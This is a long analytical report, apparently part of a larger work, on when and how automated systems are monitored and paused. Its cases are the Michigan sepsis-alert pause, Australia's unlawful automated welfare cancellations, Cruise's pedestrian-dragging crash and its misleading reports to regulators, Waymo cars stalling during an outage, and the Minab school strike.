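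In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect changes without using patient outcomes, which arrive late. Using the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, they tested whether the recent outputs of a model that predicts death within two weeks differed from its earlier ones. They found no shift when they treated the pandemic as a single period, but with a moving window of 14 days they found one in April 2020, during the first wave. A hospital that averages over too long a period can therefore miss a change that a shorter window would catch. The shifts they identified were associated with worse predictions, but a test of this kind only establishes that something has changed, so someone still has to find out whether the change matters.

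Even complete outcome data can make an effective alert look inaccurate. If an alert leads a nurse to treat a patient early enough to prevent the predicted harm, the record looks the same as that of a false alarm. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 0.16, the share of alerts that appeared correct was about 65% too low, although the model was as accurate as before. A committee that trusted those figures might abandon an effective model. Ansari and colleagues propose correcting the figures by estimating how many bad outcomes the extra treatment prevented, but this requires a good estimate of the treatment's effect. Hiding the alert for randomly chosen patients would be a more direct check, but might put those patients at risk.

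### What made stopping possible

Michigan had a committee with the authority to disable the alert, and the committee did so before anyone had established why alerts were rising. The deployer, rather than the provider, made this decision. Knight's staff had no instructions for disabling their system. Wong and colleagues conclude that hospitals using AI alerts have a responsibility to be able to assess and disable them quickly.

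The warning also reached people who could hardly ignore it, because nurses at Michigan had to deal with the alerts themselves. Knight's staff generally did not read the 97 emails about its router. But relying on complaints works only for faults that create work. If the pandemic had made the model miss cases of sepsis instead, nurses would have had fewer alerts and less reason to complain. Finlayson and colleagues recommend combining reports from clinicians with statistical monitoring. They also recommend that hospitals make reporting easy and tell the person who raised a concern what came of it.

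Finally, the alert was only advisory. Nurses and doctors could still examine patients and diagnose sepsis without it, and the hospital had no queued decisions to cancel and nothing like Knight's unwanted shares to dispose of.

That fallback may be harder to use now. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied a newer version of the model at Michigan and three other health systems. Ideally they would have run the old and new versions without showing staff the alerts, which could influence the results, but the hospitals depended on the models for patient care.

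### What the pause may have cost patients

Neither the letter nor the 24-hospital study reports what happened to Michigan's patients while the alert was off. Some may have been treated later as a result. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found that the risk of death was 19% lower where hospitals had introduced an alert. At that rate, if 14 in every 100 patients would die without an alert, about 11 would die with one.

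Michigan's loss was probably smaller. The meta-analysis covers a variety of alerts in emergency departments, and its result is an association, so other improvements in care may explain part of it. The first version of Epic's model was also poor at telling patients with sepsis from those without, according to several evaluations cited in Wong and colleagues' 2026 study. One likely reason is that it used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection. An alert that mostly follows doctors' own suspicions saves little time. In later research at the University of Michigan, reported by HealthITAnalytics, the model's accuracy was only around 53% when the researchers used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

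Keeping the alert on would also have had drawbacks, since nurses in the first wave would have spent time on hundreds of extra alerts instead of on patients. On this evidence, the pause looks reasonable. But it was a fairly easy case, because the system was advisory and may not have helped much even before the pandemic. A committee would face a harder choice with an alert that had become less accurate but was still saving lives.

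### The model since 2020

Finlayson and colleagues wrote that the committee had decommissioned the model, but Michigan later resumed using it. According to the 2026 study, the first version was triggering alerts there again before the hospital replaced it with the second. Data collection for the second version began in November 2024.

Epic released the second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned the second version this way. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, the second version did better at all four, but most of its alerts were still false. Between 13% of flagged patients (at Michigan) and 26% (at Oregon Health & Science University) had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version.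 Staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case in the following 12 hours.

The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or get far more alerts than it expected. In August 2025, Epic counted 731 hospitals using the second version and more than 100 healthcare organisations still using the first. Many of those organisations may run several hospitals.

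### When the provider changes the system

When the four health systems switched versions, they changed only the model that triggered the alert and kept the rest of their clinical routine the same. A nurse who had learned over several years how seriously to take a sepsis alert was now getting alerts from a different model.

Updating software can cause the reverse of the 2020 problem, in which the patients changed and the software did not. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines cases in which even expert users cannot tell why a system gives a different output for the same input after an update. People learn from experience when to trust a system, and an update can make that experience out of date without their knowing. Stopping all updates would not help, because a model that is never updated will drift as conditions change.

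Their example is an imaginary system that advises emergency doctors whether to treat a stroke patient on the spot, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or wait and reassess. New scanner software changes the images, so the provider retrains the model. Average accuracy improves slightly, but the advice for some elderly patients changes. Four days later, a junior doctor who doesn't know about the update keeps a patient under observation who should have been transferred, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when it installed the system, but neither can show that anyone told the doctor about the change.

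The EU's AI Act covers only part of this problem. A provider must have a high-risk system assessed again after a "substantial modification", such as a new purpose or an unplanned change that affects compliance. Many smaller updates don't meet that definition but can still change how a doctor should interpret the output. Ferrario and Hatherley propose that the provider measure several aspects of the system's behaviour at deployment and again after each update. If the two sets of measurements differ by more than a set threshold, the provider would have to tell users, for instance with a short notice on the screen where they work.

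Whether an update triggers a notice depends on what the provider measures. Suppose an update raises accuracy from 0.90 to 0.91 and the share of over-75s whom the system recommends for transfer from 0.30 to 0.42. Adding the two changes gives a distance of 0.13, above a threshold of 0.10. A provider that measured only accuracy would get 0.01 and send no notice. Comparing each update with the original system catches small changes that add up. But once a system has passed the threshold, every later update will trigger a notice unless the provider resets the starting point, and the proposal is meant to avoid frequent notices. Nobody has yet tested whether such notices help clinicians.

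The change can also come from a third company's software. In the *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, Finlayson and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths in intensive care and suddenly became less accurate after the hospital replaced the software that stored its data. The new program recorded identical measurements slightly differently. The model's provider might not hear of such a change, and clinicians who know about it may not realise that it affects the model.

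### Who monitors medical AI now

The US FDA is developing methods to detect changes in the data that medical AI receives and in its performance, according to the agency's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring*. One result is a tool for the cumulative sum test. Prathapan explains that the user enters an acceptable rate of false alarms, and the tool calculates the settings and the likely delay. *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to software that looks for breast cancer. The test monitored the share of scans that the software called negative, which a clinic can count without waiting for diagnoses. It detected a shift of 1.5 standard deviations in an average of five days, with 293 days between false alarms.

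Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to collect and analyse information on how their systems perform in use. The EU and the FDA also let providers have certain future changes assessed in advance, so that those changes don't need a new assessment later. These rules deal mainly with providers, whereas at Michigan the hospital's own staff saw the problem and acted.

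Practice lags well behind the research. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, says that hospitals never systematically re-evaluate most of the AI tools they use, and that such monitoring is rarely funded and even more rarely required. In radiology, which accounts for about three-quarters of the AI devices the FDA has authorised, Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* reports that many systems run with little monitoring, leaving clinicians to work out for themselves which results to trust.

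## Australian welfare payments, 2022–2024: the law changed and the software did not

An amendment to Australia's social security law that took effect on 8 April 2022 made one routine way of cancelling unemployed people's payments unlawful, but the software involved kept working as before. A statistical test like the one for sepsis alerts could not have caught the problem, because nothing in the data had changed.

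The software was part of the Targeted Compliance Framework, which since 2018 has penalised job seekers who miss compulsory tasks such as appointments and job searches. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is in charge of the policy. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decides the penalties, and contractors called employment service providers deal with most job seekers directly. The main account of what went wrong is *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who examines how federal agencies treat the public.

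### From a missed appointment to a cancelled payment

Suppose a job seeker with a clean record misses an appointment. If her provider finds no valid reason, it records a demerit, and she moves from what DEWR calls the Green Zone to the Warning Zone. After a third demerit, the provider interviews her to check whether her tasks are realistic, and after a fifth, Services Australia makes its own assessment. If it finds her capable of meeting her obligations, she enters the Penalty Zone. Her first failure there without a reasonable excuse costs her one week's payment, and a second costs two weeks'. After a third, she loses the payment altogether and must wait four weeks and apply again.

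A Services Australia officer investigated each failure in the Penalty Zone, but decided only whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. If not, the officer recorded the failure and the computer system immediately cancelled the job seeker's payment. The standard payment in 2025 was between A$715 and A$837 a fortnight, and the Ombudsman cites research that puts the poverty line for a single adult at A$978.

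### From "must" to "may"

Before the amendment, the law provided that DEWR's Secretary, the department's most senior official, "must" impose the penalty if a job seeker had persistently failed to meet her obligations and had no reasonable excuse. Services Australia's officers exercised this power on the Secretary's behalf. Once an officer had rejected the excuse, software could impose the penalty because no further decision was needed.

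The amendment replaced "must" with "may", so an officer who rejected an excuse now also had to consider whether cancelling the payment was the right response to that person's failure. The bill's explanatory memorandum mentions cases where a penalty "will have no practical effect or is otherwise not the appropriate response", and gives the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day. The software had no step for this decision, and the officers did not consider it.

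The word "may" allowed the agencies to cancel or not, provided somebody had considered the choice, whereas a new income limit would have changed which claims they had to refuse. A cancellation that nobody had considered could therefore be unlawful even if a conscientious officer would also have cancelled. Checking the system's outputs against a list of correct answers would not have exposed the fault, because it lay in how the agencies reached the decision.

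The agencies might have tried to automate the new choice as well. According to the Ombudsman's guide for agencies, the courts have not settled whether an official must exercise every discretion personally, and agencies should take outside legal advice before automating one. The automated decisions were still clearly the Secretary's, because the law lets the Secretary use computer programs to make decisions and treats the results as the Secretary's own.

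### The people affected

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a second report on the case, counts 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but, on average, 16% of the people using the providers' services. About a quarter of the 964 had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or a cognitive impairment.

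That is about 36 cancellations a month, in a system that handles more than 640,000 cases a month. Every cancellation under this provision was unlawful, but an error rate calculated over the whole caseload would have been about one in 17,500.

### What each group knew

DEWR itself had asked for the amendment. Its policy staff wanted the law to fit existing practice better, for instance by making it easier to restore a payment when someone gave a good excuse soon after losing it. They did not expect any process to change.

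According to DEWR, its policy staff thought the department's lawyers understood that the process included automation. The lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording implied, and later said they had never designed that wording to support automatic decisions. If so, the department had enough information to see the problem before the bill reached Parliament in May 2021. However, DEWR gave the Ombudsman this explanation in 2025 and did not provide evidence of its consultation procedures.

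Services Australia came closest to finding the problem. In April 2021 it asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and described a meeting on the subject as "critically important". After the meeting, DEWR wrote that they had identified no effects on Services Australia and could reassess if any emerged. Services Australia raised no further concerns and could not show the Ombudsman how it had reached that position.

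The providers had recorded the demerits that put people at risk of losing their payments, and all 964 people who lost them had a provider at the time. But providers did not make the final decision, and the Ombudsman's finding of unlawfulness concerns the two agencies.

Neither agency's checks found the problem after the amendment took effect, although DEWR's checks had found other faults in the software. In April 2020 its IT staff discovered a fault that kept people in the Penalty Zone too long. That fault and a second one affected 1,165 job seekers, and the repairs caused a third, which led to 99 wrong penalties. DEWR had not intended the software to behave in these ways, but it did intend the automatic cancellations, which no longer matched the law. Services Australia checked whether decisions had a basis in legislation, but it assumed that automatic cancellation had one.

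### Ten months of legal advice

On 11 September 2023, the Australian Government Solicitor (AGS), which advises the government on legal matters, warned at a meeting about a related matter that the system might be imposing penalties in ways inconsistent with the amended provision. The dates below come from the Ombudsman's reports and from DEWR's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Investigation into the Targeted Compliance Framework Draft report 1* (2025), a set of internal papers released under freedom of information law.

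| Date | Event | Days since the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2023 | AGS raises the problem | 0 |
| 20 October 2023 | DEWR formally asks for advice | 39 |
| 25 March 2024 | AGS delivers a draft | 196 |
| 28 May 2024 | By now, AGS has told DEWR to treat the draft as provisional | 260 |
| 3 July 2024 | AGS withdraws the draft and gives its likely conclusions | 296 |
| 4 July 2024 | DEWR pauses the cancellations | 297 |
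| 23 September 2024 | AGS gives its final advice | 378 |
| 27 November 2024 | DEWR informs the Ombudsman's office | 443 |
| 26 February 2025 | The Secretary announces the pause | 534 |
| 5 June 2025 | DEWR begins contacting the people affected | 633 |

DEWR asked AGS for advice within two weeks and chased it repeatedly, but the draft took five months. The Ombudsman is unsure whether DEWR should have paused the cancellations in September 2023, but thinks it knew enough to pause them once it had the draft in March. In his view, DEWR left job seekers to bear the risk instead of bearing it itself.

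Natalie James, the Secretary at the time, disagreed, replying that before July she had no advice based on "all relevant facts and circumstances" and that the system's convoluted design had made those facts hard to establish. The DEWR papers partly support her, since AGS did reconsider the March draft after receiving more information. But in July she acted on what she called "strong preliminary views", with some issues unresolved and the final advice more than eleven weeks away. If she could pause cancellations on preliminary advice in July, it seems a serious doubt could have justified a temporary pause in March.

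The chronology in the papers includes no discussion of a pause before July, but it covers only DEWR's dealings with AGS and Services Australia. Like Knight's engineers, DEWR looked for the cause before stopping anything, but it had months to decide rather than the minutes they had.

A pause would also have cost little. If the cancellations came at a steady rate, about 360 of the 985 happened after the warning, and about 120 of those after the March draft. DEWR has since paid compensation averaging about A$1,440 a person. At that rate, leaving all 360 payments in place would have cost roughly A$520,000, not much more than the A$439,142 contract for the consultancy Deloitte's later review of the system. A pause would have removed the framework's most severe penalty for persistent failures, but the framework has now operated without that penalty for more than two years.

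### A narrow pause

James's decision stopped the cancellations for persistent failures and little else. The same provision, with the same "may", also covers the one- and two-week penalties, which DEWR did not pause until 6 March 2025. Under a separate provision, job seekers could lose their payments for failing to reconnect with employment services within four weeks. DEWR paused those cancellations on 24 September 2024, but another 45 people lost payments that way between October and December. (Information Age gives a total of 1,009 people, which matches the 964 plus these 45.)

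In February 2025, seven months after the pause, Services Australia was still warning at least one job seeker by letter that another failure could lead to cancellation.

DEWR first mentioned the pause publicly in a statistical release in November 2024. The department said it had "immediately stopped" cancellations in July, when it appeared that they might have been applied incorrectly. Readers would have concluded that DEWR discovered the problem in July. The department did not mention that government lawyers had raised it ten months earlier.

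### Blame, and the comparison with Robodebt

The Ombudsman concluded that both agencies had acted contrary to law. DEWR accepted all seven of his recommendations, and Services Australia accepted the five it was responsible for. His opinion is not a court judgment, but DEWR also called the cancellations unlawful in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The Ombudsman's findings concern the agencies and their teams and do not divide blame among individuals.

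Under Robodebt, an earlier Australian scheme, the government spread people's annual income evenly across the year to calculate supposed overpayments of benefits, then demanded the money back. The method was unlawful from the start, and officials continued with it despite warnings. The automatic cancellations, by contrast, had matched the wording of the law for almost four years before the amendment. The Ombudsman quotes the July 2023 royal commission report on Robodebt, which concluded that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm.

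This difference makes the agencies less blameworthy for the first 17 months. There is no evidence that anyone at either agency had realised the cancellations were unlawful, and failing to notice a problem is usually less serious than ignoring a warning. But the amendment should not have surprised them, since DEWR had proposed it and could have checked the software before it took effect.

The difference from Robodebt matters much less after 11 September 2023. By then DEWR had a specific warning, nine weeks after a royal commission had described how unlawful automation could harm people on benefits. Unlike those responsible for Robodebt, DEWR sought advice instead of suppressing the concern. But it let the cancellations continue while it waited, and the software's earlier lawfulness made no difference to anyone who had lost four weeks' income.

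### Compensation and reform

DEWR decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if an officer had exercised the discretion lawfully. It reasoned that the government's compensation scheme requires it to establish each person's actual loss. Reviewers must therefore work out, sometimes three years later, what an officer would have decided. They can consult records of the person's circumstances, but the files contain no reasons for a decision because no officer considered the discretion at the time.

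By 1 December 2025, DEWR had recommended 651 payments totalling A$936,124.80, and 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80. The Ombudsman found the process unfair. DEWR's first letter did not tell people when the unlawful cancellation had happened, and people who wanted more money had to find old records or make a separate claim, although the mistake was the government's. The Ombudsman thought DEWR should have asked about all their losses, including stress, before deciding what to pay.

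Deloitte completed its review in 2025 and could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound or that its rules followed the law. It still advised against suspending the whole framework, because the system produced relatively few errors for its size. InnovationAus' *Australia’s automated compliance tech a global outlier* reports that Deloitte compared Australia with New Zealand, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden, none of which relied on high levels of automation.

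In December 2025 the government funded human decision-makers to consider each job seeker's circumstances before reducing or cancelling a payment. The Ombudsman found that providers' records were often minimal and generic, so these decision-makers will need better information than officers have had. Between July and September 2024, 61% of Services Australia's findings that a person could not meet her obligations were based on newly disclosed information. A job seeker who did not volunteer her circumstances to a stranger could easily have had a different result.

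The 2022 Act that changed "must" to "may" also required the Secretary to issue another safeguard, a Digital Protections Framework, but set no deadline. The framework was to cover matters such as fairness and transparency in digital employment services. DEWR worked on a draft, then put it off after the Robodebt report to wait for government-wide rules on automated decisions. The Ombudsman thought DEWR should have issued the framework and revised it later if necessary. In August 2026, DEWR was still preparing to publish a draft for consultation.

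On 26 October 2026, DEWR resumed cancelling payments for failure to reconnect and suspending them for refusing work. Five advocacy organisations objected in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations that were unlawfully operated* (the Antipoverty Centre, 2026), partly because the protections framework was still not in place. One of them, Economic Justice Australia, estimates from its own analysis that about 310,000 people have had payments cancelled illegally. The Ombudsman cites press coverage of a similar figure in connection with the reconnection rule but has not investigated those cancellations. Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026) reports that the government has invited more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation. The power to cancel payments for persistent failures is still paused, and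 People Matters reports that DEWR expects to restore it in the first quarter of 2027.

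## Cruise in San Francisco, 2023: a vehicle that moved off after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Nobody could have intervened in that pause, whereas DEWR had ten months to decide whether to stop its software. The outcome therefore depended on how engineers had programmed the car to behave after a collision.

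The taxi belonged to Cruise, which was about 79% owned by General Motors (GM). Cruise commissioned two investigations of the crash and published them in a filing with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told the authorities, and the engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash from the car's recorded data. Cruise removed parts of Exponent's analysis as confidential.

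### How the car was supposed to stop

A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work, which may include types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. When the system cannot continue, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, intended to leave the car where it is unlikely to cause harm. California's rules call the resulting state a "minimal risk condition".

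Cruise's cars had several fallbacks for faults and collisions. If a fault left the car able to drive safely for a short distance, the car would pull over and park. If it lost its main driving functions, it would stop quickly in its lane. After a collision, the software estimated how serious the impact was, partly from what the car had hit and on which side. In some cases the car then made an emergency stop. If the software rated the collision as less severe, the car made an "outermost lane stop", which meant moving to the edge of the road before stopping.

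Cruise had reasons to want its cars out of the way. Mathews (2024) reports in *Fortune* that the city had repeatedly complained about disabled Cruise cars blocking traffic.

### Nine seconds

The table gives Exponent's timings, counted from the moment the Cruise car touched the pedestrian.

| Seconds | Event | Speed of Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal | |
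| −2.9 | A Nissan in the next lane hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off again, reaching 7.7 mph | |
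| 5.8 | The software registers a fault and orders an immediate stop | |
| 8.8 | The car comes to its final stop | 0 |

The car tracked the woman and the Nissan correctly until they collided, then tracked her only intermittently as she tumbled. Just before the car hit her, its lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact, which called for an outermost lane stop instead of an emergency stop.

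The software got the pedestrian's location wrong. According to Exponent, recognising her as a person would have made no difference, because after a collision the software treated everything other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian.

A mapping error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane when it first stopped, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the position and drove on to find another.

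The dragging ended because the software misread the situation a third time. According to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, one wheel was spinning on the woman's leg, and the software mistook the difference in wheel speeds for a failed sensor. Without that mistake, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet in search of a place to stop. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified or tracked them.

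The harmful decision was therefore the fallback manoeuvre of pulling over. This might have been sensible after a minor side impact in a live traffic lane, and the software carried it out largely as Cruise had designed it. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) likewise attributes the dragging to a manoeuvre meant to improve safety, which went wrong because the car did not detect the person beneath it.

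Nothing in Exponent's findings suggests that the car had left its operational design domain. It was on a city street with a 25 mph limit, in an area where Cruise sold driverless rides, and Exponent found no hardware failure. Conditions changed only within a few feet of the car, in about three seconds. A company can keep its cars off certain roads or out of heavy rain, but it cannot rule out that somebody will end up under one. That person's safety then depends on the fallback, and Cruise's fallback relied on the same tracking that had just failed.

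### Whether a person could have prevented it

Remote agents in Cruise's Arizona control room watched the fleet and suggested routes to stuck cars. According to Mathews, the car had already begun to pull over by the time a three-second video of the crash reached them.

Cruise gave conflicting accounts of whether remote assistance was connected when the car moved. On the morning after the crash, its chief operating officer, Gil West, wrote in a message that Luu reproduces that the car moved before the connection. On 16 October, Cruise told California officials that remote assistance was connected when the car moved, but that the car made the decision by itself. Investigators could not settle what the agents saw. Cruise had laid off two of the agents before Quinn Emanuel sought interviews, and the firm had to rely on a colleague's notes, in which one agent recalled being able to "see and hear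 the bumps". The car had recorded its movements, so Exponent could time them to a hundredth of a second, but nobody had made a comparable record of what the staff knew.

On either account, a remote agent had too little time to stop the car from moving off. Exponent allows a driver two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and the car set off 1.8 seconds after the impact. A remote agent would also have needed to receive the video, understand it and send a command. At best, an agent might have shortened the dragging, which lasted about seven seconds.

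A person could have decided whether the car should move again only if the car had waited for that decision. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that Cruise could have avoided the dragging by requiring remote confirmation before a car moved after hitting a pedestrian, or by keeping a safety driver on board. Exponent's comparison supports this, as it found that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

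The first impact is more debatable. Exponent thought that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But it calculated that the car could have avoided her completely by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before contact, about half a second earlier than it did. Braking as soon as the Nissan struck her would have left about two seconds to spare. The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility of one. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* goes further and holds that the car had several ways to avoid hitting her.

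### Three more weeks on the road

People had time to make the next decision. At a 12:40 p.m. meeting on 3 October, Cruise's engineers explained the dragging to senior leaders, and the safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. West and the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, decided that the data did not justify it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event.

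Cruise had some grounds for keeping its fleet on the road. It described the crash as the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles of driving, and the sequence that led to it was unusual. But by then Cruise knew that the fallback could drag an injured person, and that the car had stopped after 20 feet only because of the wheel fault. It could have dealt with this danger without grounding the fleet, for example by keeping cars stationary after any collision with something other than a vehicle until a person had checked.

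Cruise may have had an earlier warning. A former employee told Mathews that the cars could not detect objects too close to the ground, and recalled colleagues joking that a car might run over the mayor's cat. This is one anonymous person's recollection, given after the crash, and another former employee said that Cruise had tested the cars thoroughly before starting the service. But in its later recall notice, Cruise said the defect could arise when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path.

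The cars kept carrying passengers in San Francisco until 24 October, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The company then paused its driverless service everywhere.

### What Cruise told the authorities

At 3:45 on the morning after the crash, Cruise's director of systems integrity, Matt Wood, wrote in an internal channel with 77 members that the car had moved another one or two car lengths after stopping. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials. Notes from a preparatory meeting record a company lawyer's view that the movement was the "biggest issue candidly".

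Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, then wait for questions. Staff described this as letting the video "speak for itself". Wood played it from his home computer, over an unreliable internet connection.

| Authority | 3 October | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator | The video cut out, and Cruise did not mention the dragging. It sent the full video that afternoon but left the dragging out of its written report. | The 10-day report also omitted it. The 30-day report, in early November, included it. |
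| California DMV | Cruise did not mention the dragging. The two sides disagree about whether it showed the full video. | Cruise supplied the full video on 13 October. |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides | Cruise did not mention the dragging by phone. The two sides disagree about whether it offered the video. | Cruise sent the video on 19 October, with a written answer that mentioned only the pullover. |
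| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The video played properly several times. Officials asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath, and Cruise said yes. | |

The DMV said it first learned from another government agency that the car had moved again. It might have found out sooner if the connection in its own meeting with Cruise had been better, but it should not have had to depend on that connection. As Quinn Emanuel concluded, Cruise's staff should have told the regulators what had happened, regardless of which video they showed.

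The written reports are harder to excuse, since no technical problem affected them. NHTSA required a description of events before, during and after a crash. Cruise made a paralegal mainly responsible for these reports, and he said he did not know about the dragging when he wrote the first one. One of the people meant to approve it, a deputy general counsel, had discussed the dragging that morning. For the 10-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news, including about the woman's condition. One replied that there was none, referring only to her condition, and the paralegal reported to NHTSA that there were no updates.

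Cruise also misinformed the press. Before its communications staff knew about the dragging, they drafted a statement saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after the impact. They were still giving it to reporters on the afternoon of 3 October, hours after senior leaders had discussed the dragging and decided not to change the company's public account.

Quinn Emanuel attributed all this to poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found no proof that anyone had set out to mislead them. It did not interview the regulators, so its evidence came from Cruise's side. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to a crime. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes the charge as providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation.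 The two conclusions are partly compatible, because Cruise summarised the law firm's finding as applying to the spoken briefings, while the charge concerned a written report. But the admission makes it hard to attribute the omissions to poor coordination alone.

### Liability for the dragging and for the account of it

Cruise faced separate consequences for what its car did and for what the company said about it. Only the DMV's suspension was based on both. The department found that the cars were unsafe around pedestrians and that Cruise had put the public at risk by not disclosing the pullover maneuver, which hindered the department's oversight.

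After the dragging, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and settled with the injured pedestrian for between $8 million and $12 million, according to Mathews. The police had found the Nissan's driver, who fled, most at fault for the original collision, and had also cited the pedestrian. Because of the settlement, no court decided how much responsibility Cruise bore for her injuries. By contrast, a jury did divide the blame in a 2025 case about a fatal crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance system. The responsible company would have been easy to identify in the Cruise case, because Cruise was the provider and deployer and also ran the control room.

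The fines all concerned Cruise's reporting. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.5 million under a consent order with NHTSA. It had also amended four earlier crash reports to add missing details. According to the Products Liability Law Reporter, the order runs for two years, with an optional third, and requires quarterly meetings with the regulator. The criminal case led to a $500,000 fine in November 2024. Prosecutors agreed to defer the charge for three years, on condition that Cruise cooperated and introduced a safety compliance programme. Cruise also offered the CPUC $112,500 to settle the commission's complaint.

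If Cruise had told the regulators everything on 3 October, it would probably have avoided these fines. It would still have owed the woman compensation and needed to fix the software, and it might have lost its permits anyway. But the DMV could have acted three weeks earlier.

Only the company faced the criminal charge, but many people lost their jobs. Vogt and his co-founder Dan Kan resigned. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff. The layoffs included people who had nothing to do with the crash or the reports. In December 2024, GM, which had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise, announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the cost of expansion.

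### When stopping is the wrong response

A driverless car that stops and waits for a person whenever it is in doubt can also create danger. Waymo's cars did roughly this at dark traffic signals in December 2025, when a power cut hit about a third of San Francisco. IMPO's *Waymos Caused Chaos During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), an Associated Press report, describes cars that stopped in the middle of intersections and forced other drivers to swerve around them. Waymo announced a little after 7 p.m. that it was suspending the service, according to Mission Local (2025), and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, and tow-truck operators told Axios that they had spent hours removing some of them.

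It is uncertain how much the cars added to the congestion. Waymo blames the city's gridlock mainly on the size of the outage and the number of failed signals. That is plausible, although the company has an interest in saying so. It also accepts that slow responses to its cars' requests contributed.

Such a backlog can form quickly. In a hypothetical case, 20 agents each take half a minute to answer a request, so together they answer 40 a minute. Few cars wait long if 30 requests arrive each minute. But if 50 arrive, a quarter more than the agents can answer, the queue grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach an agent.

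This does not count against requiring confirmation after a collision, which *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* recommends. Collisions with pedestrians are rare and usually happen one at a time, so an agent should be free to answer. A single stationary car also does less harm than one that moves while someone is underneath. In a power cut, however, hundreds of cars make the same request at once while blocking one another.

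The two companies therefore changed their software in opposite directions. Cruise said its update would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. Waymo announced an update that would let its cars cross dark intersections "more decisively" (Smart Cities Dive, 2025).

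## The Minab school strike, 2026: a target record that was out of date

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, and US military records apparently still listed it as part of the base. Unlike in the Cruise crash, people had time to step in, because they approved the target beforehand and the US military had about ten years to find out that the building's use had changed.

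The US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System to help select and rank targets, but no published account describes Maven ordering a strike. As in the earlier cases, though, a stored conclusion stayed in use after the facts behind it had changed. The Pentagon has investigated the school strike but has not published its findings, so most of what is known about the cause comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

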